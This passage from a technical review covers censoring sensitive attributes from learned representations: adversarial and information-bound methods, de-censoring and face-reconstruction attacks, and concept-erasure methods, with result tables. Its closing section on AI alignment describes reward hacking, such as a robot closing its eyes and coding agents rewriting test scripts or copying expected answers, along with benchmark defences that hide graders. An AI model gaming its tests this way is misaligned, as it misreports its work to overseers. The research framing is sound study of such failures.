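| Twitter | Author's age | Author | 76.22% | 57.97% | not given |
| Yelp | Review score | Author | 57.81% | 56.79% | not given |
| PIPA | Identity | Whether two heads come from the same photograph | 77.34% | 52.02% | 29.64% |

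The second table shows how often attackers predicted S correctly.

| Data set | Chance | No censoring | Adversary, direct attack | Adversary, de-censored | Information method, direct attack | Information method, de-censored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 16.00% | 32.52% | 32.00% | 32.55% | 26.60% | 27.05% |
| UTKFace | 42.52% | 62.18% | 53.28% | 59.38% | 53.30% | 54.31% |
| FaceScrub | 1.42% | 33.65% | 30.23% | 40.37% | 10.61% | 16.40% |
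| Places365 | 1.37% | 31.03% | 12.56% | 19.71% | 2.29% | 3.10% |
| Twitter | 6.93% | 38.46% | 34.27% | 36.55% | not given | not given |
| Yelp | 15.88% | 33.09% | 27.32% | 31.36% | not given | not given |
| PIPA | 68.50% | 87.95% | 69.96% | not given | 82.02% | not given |

Adversarial censoring performed badly. After de-censoring, attackers regained at least 85 per cent of their original advantage over chance on every data set except Places365 and PIPA, for which Song and Shmatikov give no de-censoring result. On PIPA, the adversary hid S from the direct attack but lowered task accuracy by 25 points.

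On FaceScrub, adversarial censoring lowered the direct attack's score only from 33.65 to 30.23 per cent, and de-censoring raised it to 40.37. The table lists that increase as 12.24 points, but the difference is 10.14, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. If the listed increase is right, either the direct attack scored 28.13 per cent or de-censoring reached 42.47.

In all of these versions, the de-censored result is higher than the 33.65 per cent for the uncensored model. But the uncensored figure comes from the weaker, direct attack, and the translation step might have improved the attack on uncensored features too, so the comparison doesn't show that censoring made identity easier to find.

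### Stronger censoring and other layers

Giving the adversary more weight did not help. On FaceScrub and Twitter, it lowered task accuracy, while inference of S became only slightly less accurate or stayed the same. On UTKFace and Yelp, inference became more accurate. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the adversary came to dominate training and made censoring counterproductive. This could happen if the encoder made its adversary confidently wrong.

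These experiments used the plain likelihood loss with a single adversary, without the label-flip loss, restarting or an ensemble, all of which had reduced leakage to later classifiers in other studies. The failure is good evidence against the plain method but weaker evidence against adversarial censoring in general.

Censoring one layer also leaves the others exposed. Song and Shmatikov considered an attacker who obtains the whole model and retrains part of it to predict S from a small set of examples. On FaceScrub, they censored the last layer at moderate strength and reused the earlier third convolutional layer. The resulting identity classifier was 7.4 points more accurate than one trained from scratch, about the same gain as without censoring. Censoring the first layer blocked this reuse, but lowered accuracy on gender by 1.7 points at moderate strength and by 45 at full strength. This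 exposure matters less for the phone and server, as long as the server receives only the censored layer.

### Replacing the adversary with a bound

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) introduced the information method in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*. An adversary's score gives only a lower bound on the mutual information I(R; S), so they derived an upper bound that training can reduce directly.

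The encoder computes R from X alone, so once X is known, S says nothing more about R. It follows that

I(R; S) = I(R; X) − H(X | S) + H(X | R, S).

The first term is everything R reveals about the input. The second is the uncertainty about the input that remains when S is known, which depends only on the data. The third is the uncertainty that remains when both R and S are known.

Suppose X consists of two independent coin tosses, S and B. If R contains both, the right-hand side is 2 − 1 + 0, so R reveals one bit about S. If R contains only B, the right-hand side is 1 − 1 + 0, so R reveals nothing about S. Removing S from R lowers the first term but not the third, because the third is conditioned on S. Removing B as well would lower the first term by one bit and raise the third by one bit, leaving I(R; S) unchanged.

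The two terms that the encoder can change are hard to calculate, so the method estimates both. As in the conditional autoencoder described earlier, the decoder receives S as well as R, and the encoder draws R from a bell curve for each input. The decoder's average log-loss is never less than H(X | R, S), so a poor decoder makes the bound too high. The penalty for the first term is the average KL divergence between each input's curve and the distribution of R over all inputs. Moyer and colleagues approximate this by comparing pairs of inputs in a batch.

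Training then maximises

average of [log p(Y | R) − (β + λ) KL(q(R | X) ‖ q(R)) + λ log p(X | R, S)].

The first term rewards useful predictions, the second compresses R, and the third rewards a decoder that can rebuild X with the help of S. β is the weight on general compression and λ is the weight on hiding S. Song and Shmatikov print a minus sign before the last term, which would reward bad reconstruction. The minus sign is probably a misprint, since their discussion assumes the correct sign.

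The bound is useful for training, but it can't show how much the finished representation leaks, because H(X | S) is unknown for real photographs. Testing for leakage still requires training classifiers on the representation afterwards.

Moyer and colleagues trained such classifiers, with up to three hidden layers, on the Adult data. Always answering "man" was right 67.5 per cent of the time on their test data. The classifiers identified sex correctly 88.8 per cent of the time from Xie and colleagues' adversarial representation and 77.6 per cent of the time from their own. Predictions of income were right 83.1 and 84.2 per cent of the time, respectively. For the same adversarial method, Roy and Boddeti's comparison gave a much lower figure for sex, 67.7 per cent. Part of the gap may come from poor training, because Moyer and colleagues found that the encoder and adversary got stuck. Their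 adversary predicted sex poorly when trained alongside the encoder, but one trained afterwards predicted it easily.

### Does censoring fail?

Song and Shmatikov write that censoring prevents overlearning only "at the cost of destroying the model's accuracy". Places365 is a clear exception, since the information method cut the accuracy of inferring the scene category from 31.03 to 2.29 per cent while task accuracy fell by 1.59 points.

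Nearly all of the direct attack's remaining 2.29 per cent accuracy may be unavoidable. The chance level of 1.37 per cent equals 5/365, which suggests that an answer counted as correct if the true category was among the attacker's five best guesses. If so, someone who knew only the model's prediction, "indoors" or "outdoors", could guess five categories of that kind and be right about 2.5 per cent of the time. By that measure, the direct attack had not recovered everything the prediction reveals. De-censoring reached 3.10 per cent, about 0.6 points above the 2.5 per cent available from the prediction alone.

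The information method also did fairly well on FaceScrub. It halved the attack's accuracy, from 33.65 to 16.40 per cent, even after de-censoring, and lowered accuracy on gender by 1.1 points. A 16 per cent chance of identifying someone is too high for serious privacy, but the model remained usable.

Results elsewhere were worse, partly because tasks differ in how much information they need. Song and Shmatikov set β to 0.01 and λ to 0.0001, so β supplied 99 per cent of the weight on compression. The encoder was therefore pushed to remove S mainly by being pushed to remove any detail the task did not need. Deciding whether a scene is indoors takes at most one bit of information, so an encoder can discard nearly everything else. Telling 2,000 people apart, as on PIPA, can take up to 11 bits. Compression ruined performance on that task, yet S was still easy to infer.

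Compression also works less well when S helps to predict Y. *Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting* (2019) states that compression can remove an S that is unrelated to Y, but not one that is correlated with it. Age is useful for predicting mortality, so on the Health data an encoder can predict better by keeping some information about age. Song and Shmatikov report an association of only 0.149 between the two, but if they divided by the wrong number here too, the true value is about 0.42.

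Neither reason explains why more of S survived on FaceScrub than on Places365, since predicting gender also takes only one bit. The cause may be the standard weights, which Song and Shmatikov took from earlier papers and used for every data set. Raising β lowered inference of S further, but some models then failed to learn their task. Raising λ stopped models from learning the task without reducing inference on Health, UTKFace or FaceScrub. Song and Shmatikov attribute this to the reconstruction term, which became so large that R kept information about X.

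Later results with an adversary are better, but some need careful reading. Klein and Nabi report that on CelebA faces their entropy method predicted the target attributes with 90 per cent accuracy, while the attacker identified the person less than 1 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so the attacker could still have been right ten or more times as often as chance. Their table also probably contains a copying error. It gives the attacker 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 after ordinary adversarial training, which makes the 16 per cent for their own method look like a huge improvement. But the row repeats the figures for ordinary adversarial training on the German credit data, and Roy and Boddeti had measured 15.4 per cent on CIFAR-100.

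### Attributes that nobody listed

Both methods require the developer to choose S in advance and supply examples with different values of S. Song and Shmatikov showed why this is a problem by training gender classifiers on faces of a single race. They then ran faces of four races through each classifier and trained an attacker to infer race from the representation.

| Race in the training data | Attacker's accuracy on race |
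|---|---|
| White | 61.95% |
| Black | 61.99% |
| Asian | 60.85% |
| Indian | 60.81% |
| All races | 62.18% |

Chance was 42.52 per cent. Leaving the other races out of the training data made almost no difference to what the representation revealed.

An adversary trained on the same single-race data could not have helped, because it would have had only one value of S to predict. It would have been right every time whatever the encoder did, and so would have given the encoder no gradient. A developer could train the adversary on other photographs, but only if they had already thought of race as an attribute to censor.

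Even an encoder with random weights may preserve enough of a picture for an attacker to infer race, so the test does not establish that training on gender caused the model to encode race. For privacy, the source of the information hardly matters, since the attacker succeeds either way.

Large pretrained models have the same problem. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested five models that turn brain scans into embeddings. None had been trained to predict sex, yet a random forest predicted it from the embeddings of people outside its training data. Its accuracy, averaged over the two sexes, ranged from 68 to 91 per cent on one data set and from 69 to 95 per cent on another. The embeddings that were best for linking two scans of the same person were not always the ones that most revealed sex, so reducing one risk may not reduce the other.

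*TrustCLIP* gives a similar example for features trained to resist reconstruction. A detector found a face in 70.2 per cent of reconstructions from the ordinary features but only 19.8 per cent from the protected ones. A linear classifier could still predict hair colour correctly from the protected features 89.9 per cent of the time, compared with 91.4 per cent from the ordinary ones. *TrustCLIP* counts this as preserved usefulness, but it would be a leak for somebody who wanted to hide their hair colour.

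### Attacks and audits from 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks show how much a test's result depends on the attacker's training. In *FaceLinkGen*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that let a server verify a person without seeing their face. In earlier tests of two of these systems, MinusFace and PartialFace, a network trained to reconstruct the face had failed. Guo and colleagues reproduced that failure with the original training setup, and Face++, a commercial face-matching service, accepted less than 1 per cent of the reconstructions as the right person. When Guo and colleagues added normalisation layers and changed the optimiser, but left the protection unchanged, Face++ accepted 99.8 and 100 per cent for the two systems.

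A third system, DecoyFace, inserts another person's face as a decoy for reconstruction networks, and the improved network succeeded only 1.4 per cent of the time. FaceLinkGen gets round this defence with a method close to de-censoring. It trains a copy of a face recogniser to produce, from the protected data, the embedding that the original produces from the unprotected photograph. An image generator then turns the embedding into a face, and Face++ accepted 81 per cent of these faces.

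The trained copy also helped to reveal attributes:

| Input | Gender | Race, in 7 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 94.3% | 71.3% |
| MinusFace | 92.5% | 65.0% |
| PartialFace | 93.5% | 68.6% |
| DecoyFace | 89.4% | 62.2% |

These systems have to preserve identity so that the server can verify people, and they are designed to hide what the face looks like rather than one chosen attribute S. The results are therefore more useful for learning how to test a representation than for judging whether an adversary can hide gender.

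Guo and colleagues also attacked TIP-IM, the face anonymiser with the best overall score in Wei and colleagues' comparison. Before the attack, a recogniser searching more than 107,000 pictures ranked the right person first for 3.1 per cent of faces. After training on 2,048 photographs of other people, FaceLinkGen ranked the right person first for 89.6 per cent, and a reconstruction network did so for 96.9 per cent.

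*What Your Features Reveal* (2025) reconstructs the input photographs themselves from the intermediate features of split models. It does this for several common image networks, without access to their parameters and with few training pairs.

*TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough audit of methods that censor face embeddings. They compared ten earlier methods with a new one, training four kinds of attacker on each and judging it by the most successful. They also measured how many pairs of photographs of the same person a recogniser still accepted when its threshold let through one false match in 1,000. On unprotected embeddings, the recogniser accepted 97.6 per cent of these pairs, and the best attacker identified gender 96 per cent of the time.

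The table shows the highest share of genuine pairs that each method kept while the best attacker's accuracy at predicting gender stayed within a given limit.

| Method | Limit of 52.5% | Limit of 60% | Limit of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SensitiveNets, trained against a gender detector | never reached | never reached | never reached |
| DVPF, based on information bounds | 8.2% | 32.7% | 65.8% |
| Keeping only the leading principal components | 5.1% | 82.3% | 82.3% |
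| FaRM, no adversary | 76.7% | 80.0% | 84.6% |
| TEMPER | 82.4% | 94.2% | 95.2% |

The attacker never scored below 92 per cent against SensitiveNets. The control in the third row, which shortens the embedding without using any gender labels, lowered the attack score more than several methods designed to hide gender. A low score may therefore reflect lost detail rather than successful censoring of the chosen attribute.

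TEMPER uses an adversary with the entropy loss. Its encoder is a linear map that starts from the leading principal components, and a further term keeps photographs of the same person similar. Without that term and with a random starting point, strong censoring raised the attacker's accuracy from 66.3 per cent with no adversary to 71.8 per cent. Song and Shmatikov had seen a similar effect on UTKFace and Yelp. In another variant, the adversary used in training scored at most 51.8 per cent, while a later classifier scored at least 62.2 per cent.

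A template that identifies a person also reveals that person's gender, so Öztürk and colleagues tested only people whose labelled templates the attacker did not have. Their results for ethnicity also depended on the attacker's data. In one TEMPER setting, where chance accuracy was 25 per cent, the best attacker's accuracy rose from 36.2 to 53.4 per cent when it trained on other people from the test collection.

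Two studies avoid giving the attacker a readable representation. *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) found that compression, template protection and differential privacy all leaked gender, age or ethnicity, while encrypting the embeddings reduced attackers' accuracy to chance with little loss of recognition accuracy. *A Responsible Face Recognition Approach for Small and Mid-Scale Systems* (2025) stores a small personal neural network for each user instead of an embedding, and attackers inferred gender correctly only about half the time. Both methods are designed for checking who someone is, whereas a developer who wants to share a representation for many other uses still has to let the recipient read it.

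## Erasing attributes from the embeddings of pretrained models

People who share embeddings often did not train the model that produces them. A hospital might run its X-rays through a public image model and send the resulting lists of numbers to a research partner. Retraining that model against an adversary could be slow and expensive, so the hospital can instead edit the embeddings to remove the attribute. Researchers call this concept erasure. The term also refers to a different task, stopping an image generator from drawing a concept such as an artist's style. Here the input X is the embedding from the pretrained model, and R is the edited version.

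### Demographic traces in tweets

One argument for other methods was a failure of adversarial training on text. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained small networks on about 160,000 tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They also trained an adversary, using a gradient reversal layer, to predict the author's race, gender or age. The race labels came from a model that used the author's location and choice of words, so they were closely tied to dialect.

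After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Task | Hidden attribute | Later classifier, no adversary in training | Adversary, during training | Later classifier, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
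| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 51.0% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 53.9% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 50.5% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 50.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

(The adversary's figures follow from the gaps listed in the paper, whose text gives 49.0 per cent for the first row.)

For gender and age, adversarial training removed less than a quarter of the leakage. On tweets held out from the adversarial training, the later classifier predicted race from the sentiment encoder's output with 59.7 per cent accuracy, up from 56.0. Elazar and Goldberg then tried making the adversary larger, giving it more weight, and using several adversaries at once. Each change helped somewhat, but none removed all the demographic information. Restarting the adversary, which later worked well for Wu and colleagues on video, brought no further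 improvement.

Elazar and Goldberg also tested DeepMoji, an encoder that other researchers had trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emojis suits a sentence. Classifiers predicted race, gender and age from its embeddings about as accurately as networks that Elazar and Goldberg trained directly to predict these attributes. The classifiers' accuracy was 84.7 per cent for race, 67.2 for gender and 67.1 for age, compared with 83.9, 67.7 and 64.8 for the networks.

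### What linear erasure guarantees

In 2020 Elazar and Goldberg helped develop iterative nullspace projection, an early erasure method. It trains a linear classifier to predict S, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives a formula that performs the erasure in one step.

The formula relies on an equivalence. Every group has the same average embedding if and only if no linear predictor of S can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant answer under any convex loss, such as log-loss or squared error. Convexity explains why equal averages are enough. Replacing each person's embedding with their group's average can't raise a linear predictor's average loss. If the group averages are equal, this gives everyone the same embedding, so the predictor can only give a constant answer.

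LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible. It rescales the data so that the variance is the same in every direction, removes the direction that separates the group averages, and reverses the rescaling. For two groups this reduces to

R = X − δ × [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (X − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ],

where δ is the difference between the two group averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings.

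Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The second is +1 or −1 with equal probability, regardless of S. The first is the second plus 1 when S = 1, and the second minus 1 when S = 0. The group averages are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which differ only in the first number. Setting the first number to zero would make the averages equal, but LEACE does so while changing the embedding less.

| S | Original X | First number set to zero | LEACE |
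|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 0 | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared change | | 2 | 1 |

The formula subtracts the difference between the two numbers from the first, which removes the signal and keeps the harmless quantity in both places.

In this example the groups end up identical, so no classifier can tell them apart. LEACE doesn't guarantee that in general. Suppose the harmless quantity is +3 or −3 when S = 1, and still +1 or −1 when S = 0. The formula works out the same, and R is (3, 3) or (−3, −3) when S = 1 and (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when S = 0. Both groups average zero, so logistic regression learns nothing about S. But a classifier that checks whether the first number is more than 2 away from zero is right every time.

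*LEACE* also lists statistical parity for linear classifiers among its equivalent conditions, but giving two groups the same average embedding equalises only their average scores. The classifier can still say yes to one group more often than the other. Zemel and colleagues' penalty on differences in averages had the same limitation.

### Obliviator: measuring nonlinear dependence directly

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) try to remove nonlinear traces without training an adversary. They use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between functions of R and functions of S over a large family of functions. In the last example, the first number has zero covariance with S, but its square has a covariance of 2. For suitable families, HSIC is zero only when R and S are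 independent.

A program can estimate it without listing the functions. It makes a table K_R of how similar each pair of people's representations are, and a table K_S of how similar their values of S are. For n people,

HSIC(R, S) ≈ (1/n²) × trace(K_R H K_S H),

where H is a matrix that subtracts averages. The result is high when people with similar representations also tend to have the same S.

Obliviator's encoder minimises

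HSIC(R, S) − τ_Y HSIC(R, Y) − τ_X HSIC(R, X) − τ_i HSIC(R, X_i),

where X_i is the encoder's input in the current round and the τ's are weights. The last three terms reward R for staying related to the task and to the earlier embeddings. If Y is unavailable, the program drops its term. The method then works in rounds:

1. Train a small encoder, with one hidden layer of 256 units, for 25 to 30 passes through the data.
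2. Find functions of its output that vary as closely as possible with X, X_i and Y but have no covariance with S. An eigenvalue calculation does this.
3. Feed the values of those functions to a new encoder, and repeat until classifiers can barely predict S.

Akbari and colleagues tested this on embeddings from four language models released between 2018 and 2024. The main data set, Bias in Bios, consists of short biographies. Y is the person's profession, one of 28, and S is their gender; 53.7 per cent are men. Two other data sets come from the tweet collection that Elazar and Goldberg used for race. To measure leakage, Akbari and colleagues trained three neural networks and seven support vector machines, another kind of nonlinear classifier, and reported the result from the most accurate one.

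The competitors included Adversarial Scrubbing, a 2021 method that retrains the language model against an adversary. On BERT fine-tuned for each task, the best competitor still left S predictable 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. Obliviator reduced the predictability of S to near chance on all three data sets and kept more task accuracy at every level of leakage.

Removing the last traces of an attribute was slow. On fine-tuned BERT, with profession labels, erasing gender took about 98 minutes, and about 95 per cent of that time was spent lowering the attackers' accuracy from 63 per cent to chance. The loss of utility depended on how closely S and Y were related in the data. With DeepMoji embeddings and balanced tweets, lowering race accuracy to 55 per cent reduced sentiment accuracy only from 75.4 to 74.5 per cent. When 80 per cent of the happy tweets and 20 per cent of the sad ones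 were in African-American English, the same degree of erasure reduced it from 72.4 to 57.8 per cent.

An ablation by Akbari and colleagues shows that testing with neural networks alone can miss information left in a representation. They trained a single, larger encoder on the same objective, without the rounds. Neural networks trained on its output did no better than chance, but a support vector machine was right about 80 per cent of the time. After the eigenvalue step shortened the representation, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The longer representation had contained the information in a form that was hard for the networks to learn, much as Song and Shmatikov had found with de-censoring.

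### Rebuilding the embedding when S is known

Obliviator's terms for preserving information have a weakness, according to Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. HSIC depends on the scale and geometry of R, so a representation can score higher without containing more information. They keep HSIC for hiding S but use a decoder for preserving everything else. Their loss is

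average of ‖X − g(R, S)‖² + λ HSIC(R, S),

where the decoder g receives S as a second input. This is close to Edwards and Storkey's objective without a predictor, with HSIC in place of the adversary. Supplying S to the decoder avoids the conflict between hiding S and rebuilding X, as it did in the censored autoencoders for handwritten digits.

The identity that Moyer and colleagues used explains why reconstruction is the right goal. If R is independent of S, the identity becomes

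I(R; X) = H(X | S) − H(X | R, S).

The encoder can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero when the decoder reconstructs X perfectly from R and S. An R that is independent of S and allows perfect reconstruction therefore contains as much information about X as any representation independent of S can.

Simai and colleagues build on this to prove that such a representation keeps everything in the embedding except S. The proof assumes that X combines S with other content that is independent of S. Biographies break this assumption if some professions have a larger share of women than others. The proof also describes a perfect solution, which training is not guaranteed to reach.

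Training itself is simple. The encoder and decoder are two-layer networks that train together for up to 500 passes through the data, with no opponent and no alternating steps. The encoder outputs 512 numbers. It uses no profession labels, yet on Bias in Bios it kept more information about professions than Obliviator did:

| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
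|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The figures are approximate, and the upper end of Obliviator's range generally comes from the version with profession labels. On the original BERT embeddings, profession accuracy was about 80.5 per cent. Simai and colleagues report the best trade-off from five runs of each method, so the absolute figures probably overstate performance a little. In the Llama result, gender accuracy is also still 9 points above chance.

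The claimed advantage in speed is less certain. Simai and colleagues report that their method took 549 seconds on BERT embeddings of the biographies and that Obliviator took 1,506. But Akbari and colleagues report that Obliviator took 483 seconds to erase gender from the same kind of embeddings, on an older graphics processor.

Their own checks show that the erasure was incomplete. On the mention task, where always giving the same answer is right 50.1 per cent of the time, a neural network predicted race with 52.9 per cent accuracy. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the answers of the most similar training examples, reached 57.3 per cent.

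They also tested for independence without relying on a classifier. A permutation test shuffles the values of S many times and checks whether the HSIC of the real data is larger than nearly all those computed after shuffling. With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test never detected dependence between R and race. With 5,000, it did so in 13 of 20 samples on the mention task and 10 of 20 on the sentiment task, when chance alone would produce about one in 20. The dependence is weak, but it means the condition the proof requires doesn't hold.

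The decoder can also change S by rebuilding the embedding with a different value. Simai and colleagues used this to make the language model Qwen2.5-7B less toxic. Classifiers using the model's internal states could originally tell toxic from non-toxic prompts with 86.8 per cent accuracy. MiMiC, an older method that shifts and stretches the states, reduced accuracy to 71.3 per cent, but it returned to 84.9 per cent when an attacker who knew the MiMiC formula reversed it. The new method cannot be reversed this way because it compresses the states to only 512 numbers, and accuracy stayed at 77.1 per cent.

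### Erasure and adversarial training compared

Akbari and colleagues compared erasure directly with an adversarial method, and erasure did better. The mention task allows a looser comparison. Elazar and Goldberg's adversarial encoder predicted mentions with 81.5 per cent accuracy, and a classifier could predict race from its representations with 63.1 per cent accuracy. With Simai and colleagues' method, the most successful of the three extra classifiers predicted race with 57.3 per cent accuracy, but mention accuracy was only about 70 per cent. Neither result is clearly better, because Elazar and Goldberg trained their encoder to predict mentions, while Simai and colleagues edited BERT embeddings without using mention labels.

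HSIC has an advantage in training because the program recalculates it from the data at each step. It can't lag behind the encoder or make confident but wrong predictions, as an adversary can. But it is still an estimate from a limited sample, and it depends on how the program defines similarity. Akbari and colleagues' single encoder shows that an encoder trained to lower HSIC can still leak a lot of information about the attribute.

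In Öztürk and colleagues' audit, the adversarial method TEMPER did better than FaRM, an erasure method without an adversary. TEMPER edits existing embeddings, so a developer can use an adversary without retraining the large model. Testing the finished embeddings with several kinds of strong classifier matters more than the choice between HSIC and an adversary.

### Leakage beyond what the task reveals

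The methods described so far are designed to make R independent of S across the whole population. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, argue that this is often the wrong target for data shared for a particular task. If S and Y are related, anyone who learns Y also learns something about S, which is the leakage floor described earlier. Conditional leakage is the information R contains about S beyond what Y already provides.

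Suppose S and Y are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they agree for 80 per cent of people. The table compares four representations. Total leakage is the gain over guessing, and conditional leakage is the gain over knowing only Y.

| What R contains | S predicted from R | S predicted from Y | S predicted from R and Y | Total leakage | Conditional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 0 points |
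| Y | 80% | 80% | 80% | 30 points | 0 points |
| Whether S and Y agree | 50% | 80% | 100% | 0 points | 20 points |
| S | 100% | 80% | 100% | 50 points | 20 points |

A representation R that contains only Y fails the usual test, even though it reveals no more about S than the task requires. An R that records whether S and Y agree passes the test perfectly, but anyone who also knows Y can work out S for everyone.

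Removing both kinds of leakage is impossible if R is to stay useful and S and Y are related. Take any score computed from R, and suppose it has no conditional leakage. Its average is then g₁ for people with Y = 1 and g₀ for people with Y = 0, whatever their S. If π₁ and π₀ are the proportions with Y = 1 in the two groups defined by S, the groups' average scores differ by

(π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀).

LEACE makes this difference zero for every linear score. Since π₁ and π₀ are not equal, g₁ must equal g₀, so the score can't separate the two values of Y on average. He and colleagues prove a similar result for full independence, so the same choice applies to Obliviator and the conditional autoencoder. Statistical parity conflicts with equalised odds for the same reason. Which kind of leakage to remove depends on the purpose. A lender who wants equal approval rates has to limit total leakage, while a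 hospital that has agreed to share a diagnosis needs to limit what else the embeddings reveal.

### Erasing within each diagnosis

He and colleagues adapted LEACE for the hospital. Their version, TC-LEACE, finds the direction that separates the average embeddings of the two groups defined by S, once among people with Y = 1 and once among people with Y = 0. It then removes both directions from everyone's embeddings with a single formula, again changing them as little as possible on average. Fitting the formula requires labels for both Y and S, but applying it to new embeddings requires neither.

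They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, using embeddings from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. Y was whether the patient had a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and S was whether the X-ray showed a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. About 88 per cent of the X-rays with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11 per cent of the others.

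The table shows AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. In the second column, attackers are also given the diagnosis and are scored only on pairs of patients with the same diagnosis.

| Embeddings | Tube, from embedding alone | Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | Pneumothorax, linear classifier | Pneumothorax, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.934 | 0.870 | 0.907 | 0.918 |
| LEACE | 0.804 | 0.771 | 0.731 | 0.897 |
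| TC-LEACE | 0.857 | 0.767 | 0.865 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, attackers could still identify the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771. An auditor who only compared the AUC of 0.804 for LEACE with the 0.886 obtained from the diagnosis alone would miss this and conclude that the embeddings reveal nothing extra.

LEACE also made linear classifiers much worse at finding a pneumothorax. It lowered the scores of patients with tubes to bring their average down to everyone else's, so treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. TC-LEACE avoided about three-quarters of the total loss, with nearly the same conditional leakage. This clearly helps a recipient who uses a linear classifier, but helps one who uses a neural network very little.

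Another defence made the tube easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. It measures how the average embedding differs between pictures with and without a tube, then subtracts that difference from the embeddings of pictures with one. Much of the difference is due to the pneumothorax, so among patients who all have a pneumothorax, those with a tube end up with embeddings that look unusually healthy, which makes them identifiable. Across three image models, the defence raised a neural network's AUC for detecting the tube within a diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the unedited embeddings.

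He and colleagues repeated the comparison on 85 pairs of attributes in the CelebA face photographs, using four image models. After LEACE, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the formula and about 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs, while a neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90. LEACE left 91 to 97 per cent of the conditional leakage in place. TC-LEACE helped linear classifiers mainly when the two attributes were strongly related, and its average benefit over all 85 pairs was not significant on the statistical test they had set in advance.

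The medical result comes from one pair of attributes, and each test set had only 34 pictures with a tube and no pneumothorax. TC-LEACE is also a linear method, and an AUC of 0.767 is far too high for a hospital that wants to keep treatment history private. He and colleagues did not build a nonlinear version. One could use the adversary that Madras and colleagues designed for equalised odds, which receives Y along with R and so penalises conditional leakage, including nonlinear leakage. A hospital could train a small encoder against this adversary on its existing embeddings.

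## Proposals to limit what an AI system represents

Two proposals in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, would use an adversary to keep information from the system itself. The recipient of R would be the part of the system that chooses actions, and the designers want that part to lack knowledge it could use to do harm. In the earlier cases, the encoder hid S from an outside recipient.

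### Blinding an agent to its reward

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, suggested "adversarial blinding" as one of several ways to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes instead of cleaning.

Amodei and colleagues give no procedure, but designers could train the robot in many offices, using its own camera to determine the reward in some and a ceiling camera in others. S records which camera determines the reward, and an adversary tries to predict S from the robot's internal representation R. If the encoder learns to hide S, the robot can't plan to cover the camera that determines its reward. Amodei and colleagues compare the idea to cross-validation, which tests a model on data kept out of its training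 so that memorising the answers does not help.

Blinding can only prevent hacks that depend on the hidden information. Suppose the robot happens to close its eyes and gets a high reward. Training then makes it more likely to close them again, whether or not it represents why the reward was high. A robot needs no information to always close its eyes, so even a constant R would allow this hack.

Another suggestion on the same list, "variable indifference", would let the agent know about the reward function or human behaviour but stop it from trying to change them. Amodei and colleagues warn that designers would have to make sure they had identified the real variables and not imperfect stand-ins.

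Reward hacking is now a practical problem for coding agents, which are usually scored by automatic tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, gives each agent a folder containing the problem, a solution file, some of the test cases and the script that runs them. The agent can edit all of these, so it could rewrite the script or copy the expected answers into its solution. The benchmark holds back a random 30 per cent of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. The grading program for *FrogNano* (2026), a small coding agent, replaces the test files with its own hidden versions, discarding any changes the agent made. The agent has network access and might find the hidden tests online; the project counts doing so as reward hacking.

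Both projects withhold the grader from the agent's input and do not alter the agent's representations. This is much simpler than training against an adversary, but it hides only the particular tests, so the agent can still use general knowledge of how programmers write tests.

### Censoring knowledge outside a task

The second proposal came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and builds directly on Edwards and Storkey's method. It starts from the worry that a system capable of general reasoning may solve a narrow task by means that lie outside it. A system that should change some object might alter its own sensors instead, or might manipulate the people involved. Forbidding such actions directly would require an exact definition of where the task's domain ends. The proposal limits what the system knows outside the domain:

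1. Choose a variable S that tests for knowledge outside the domain.
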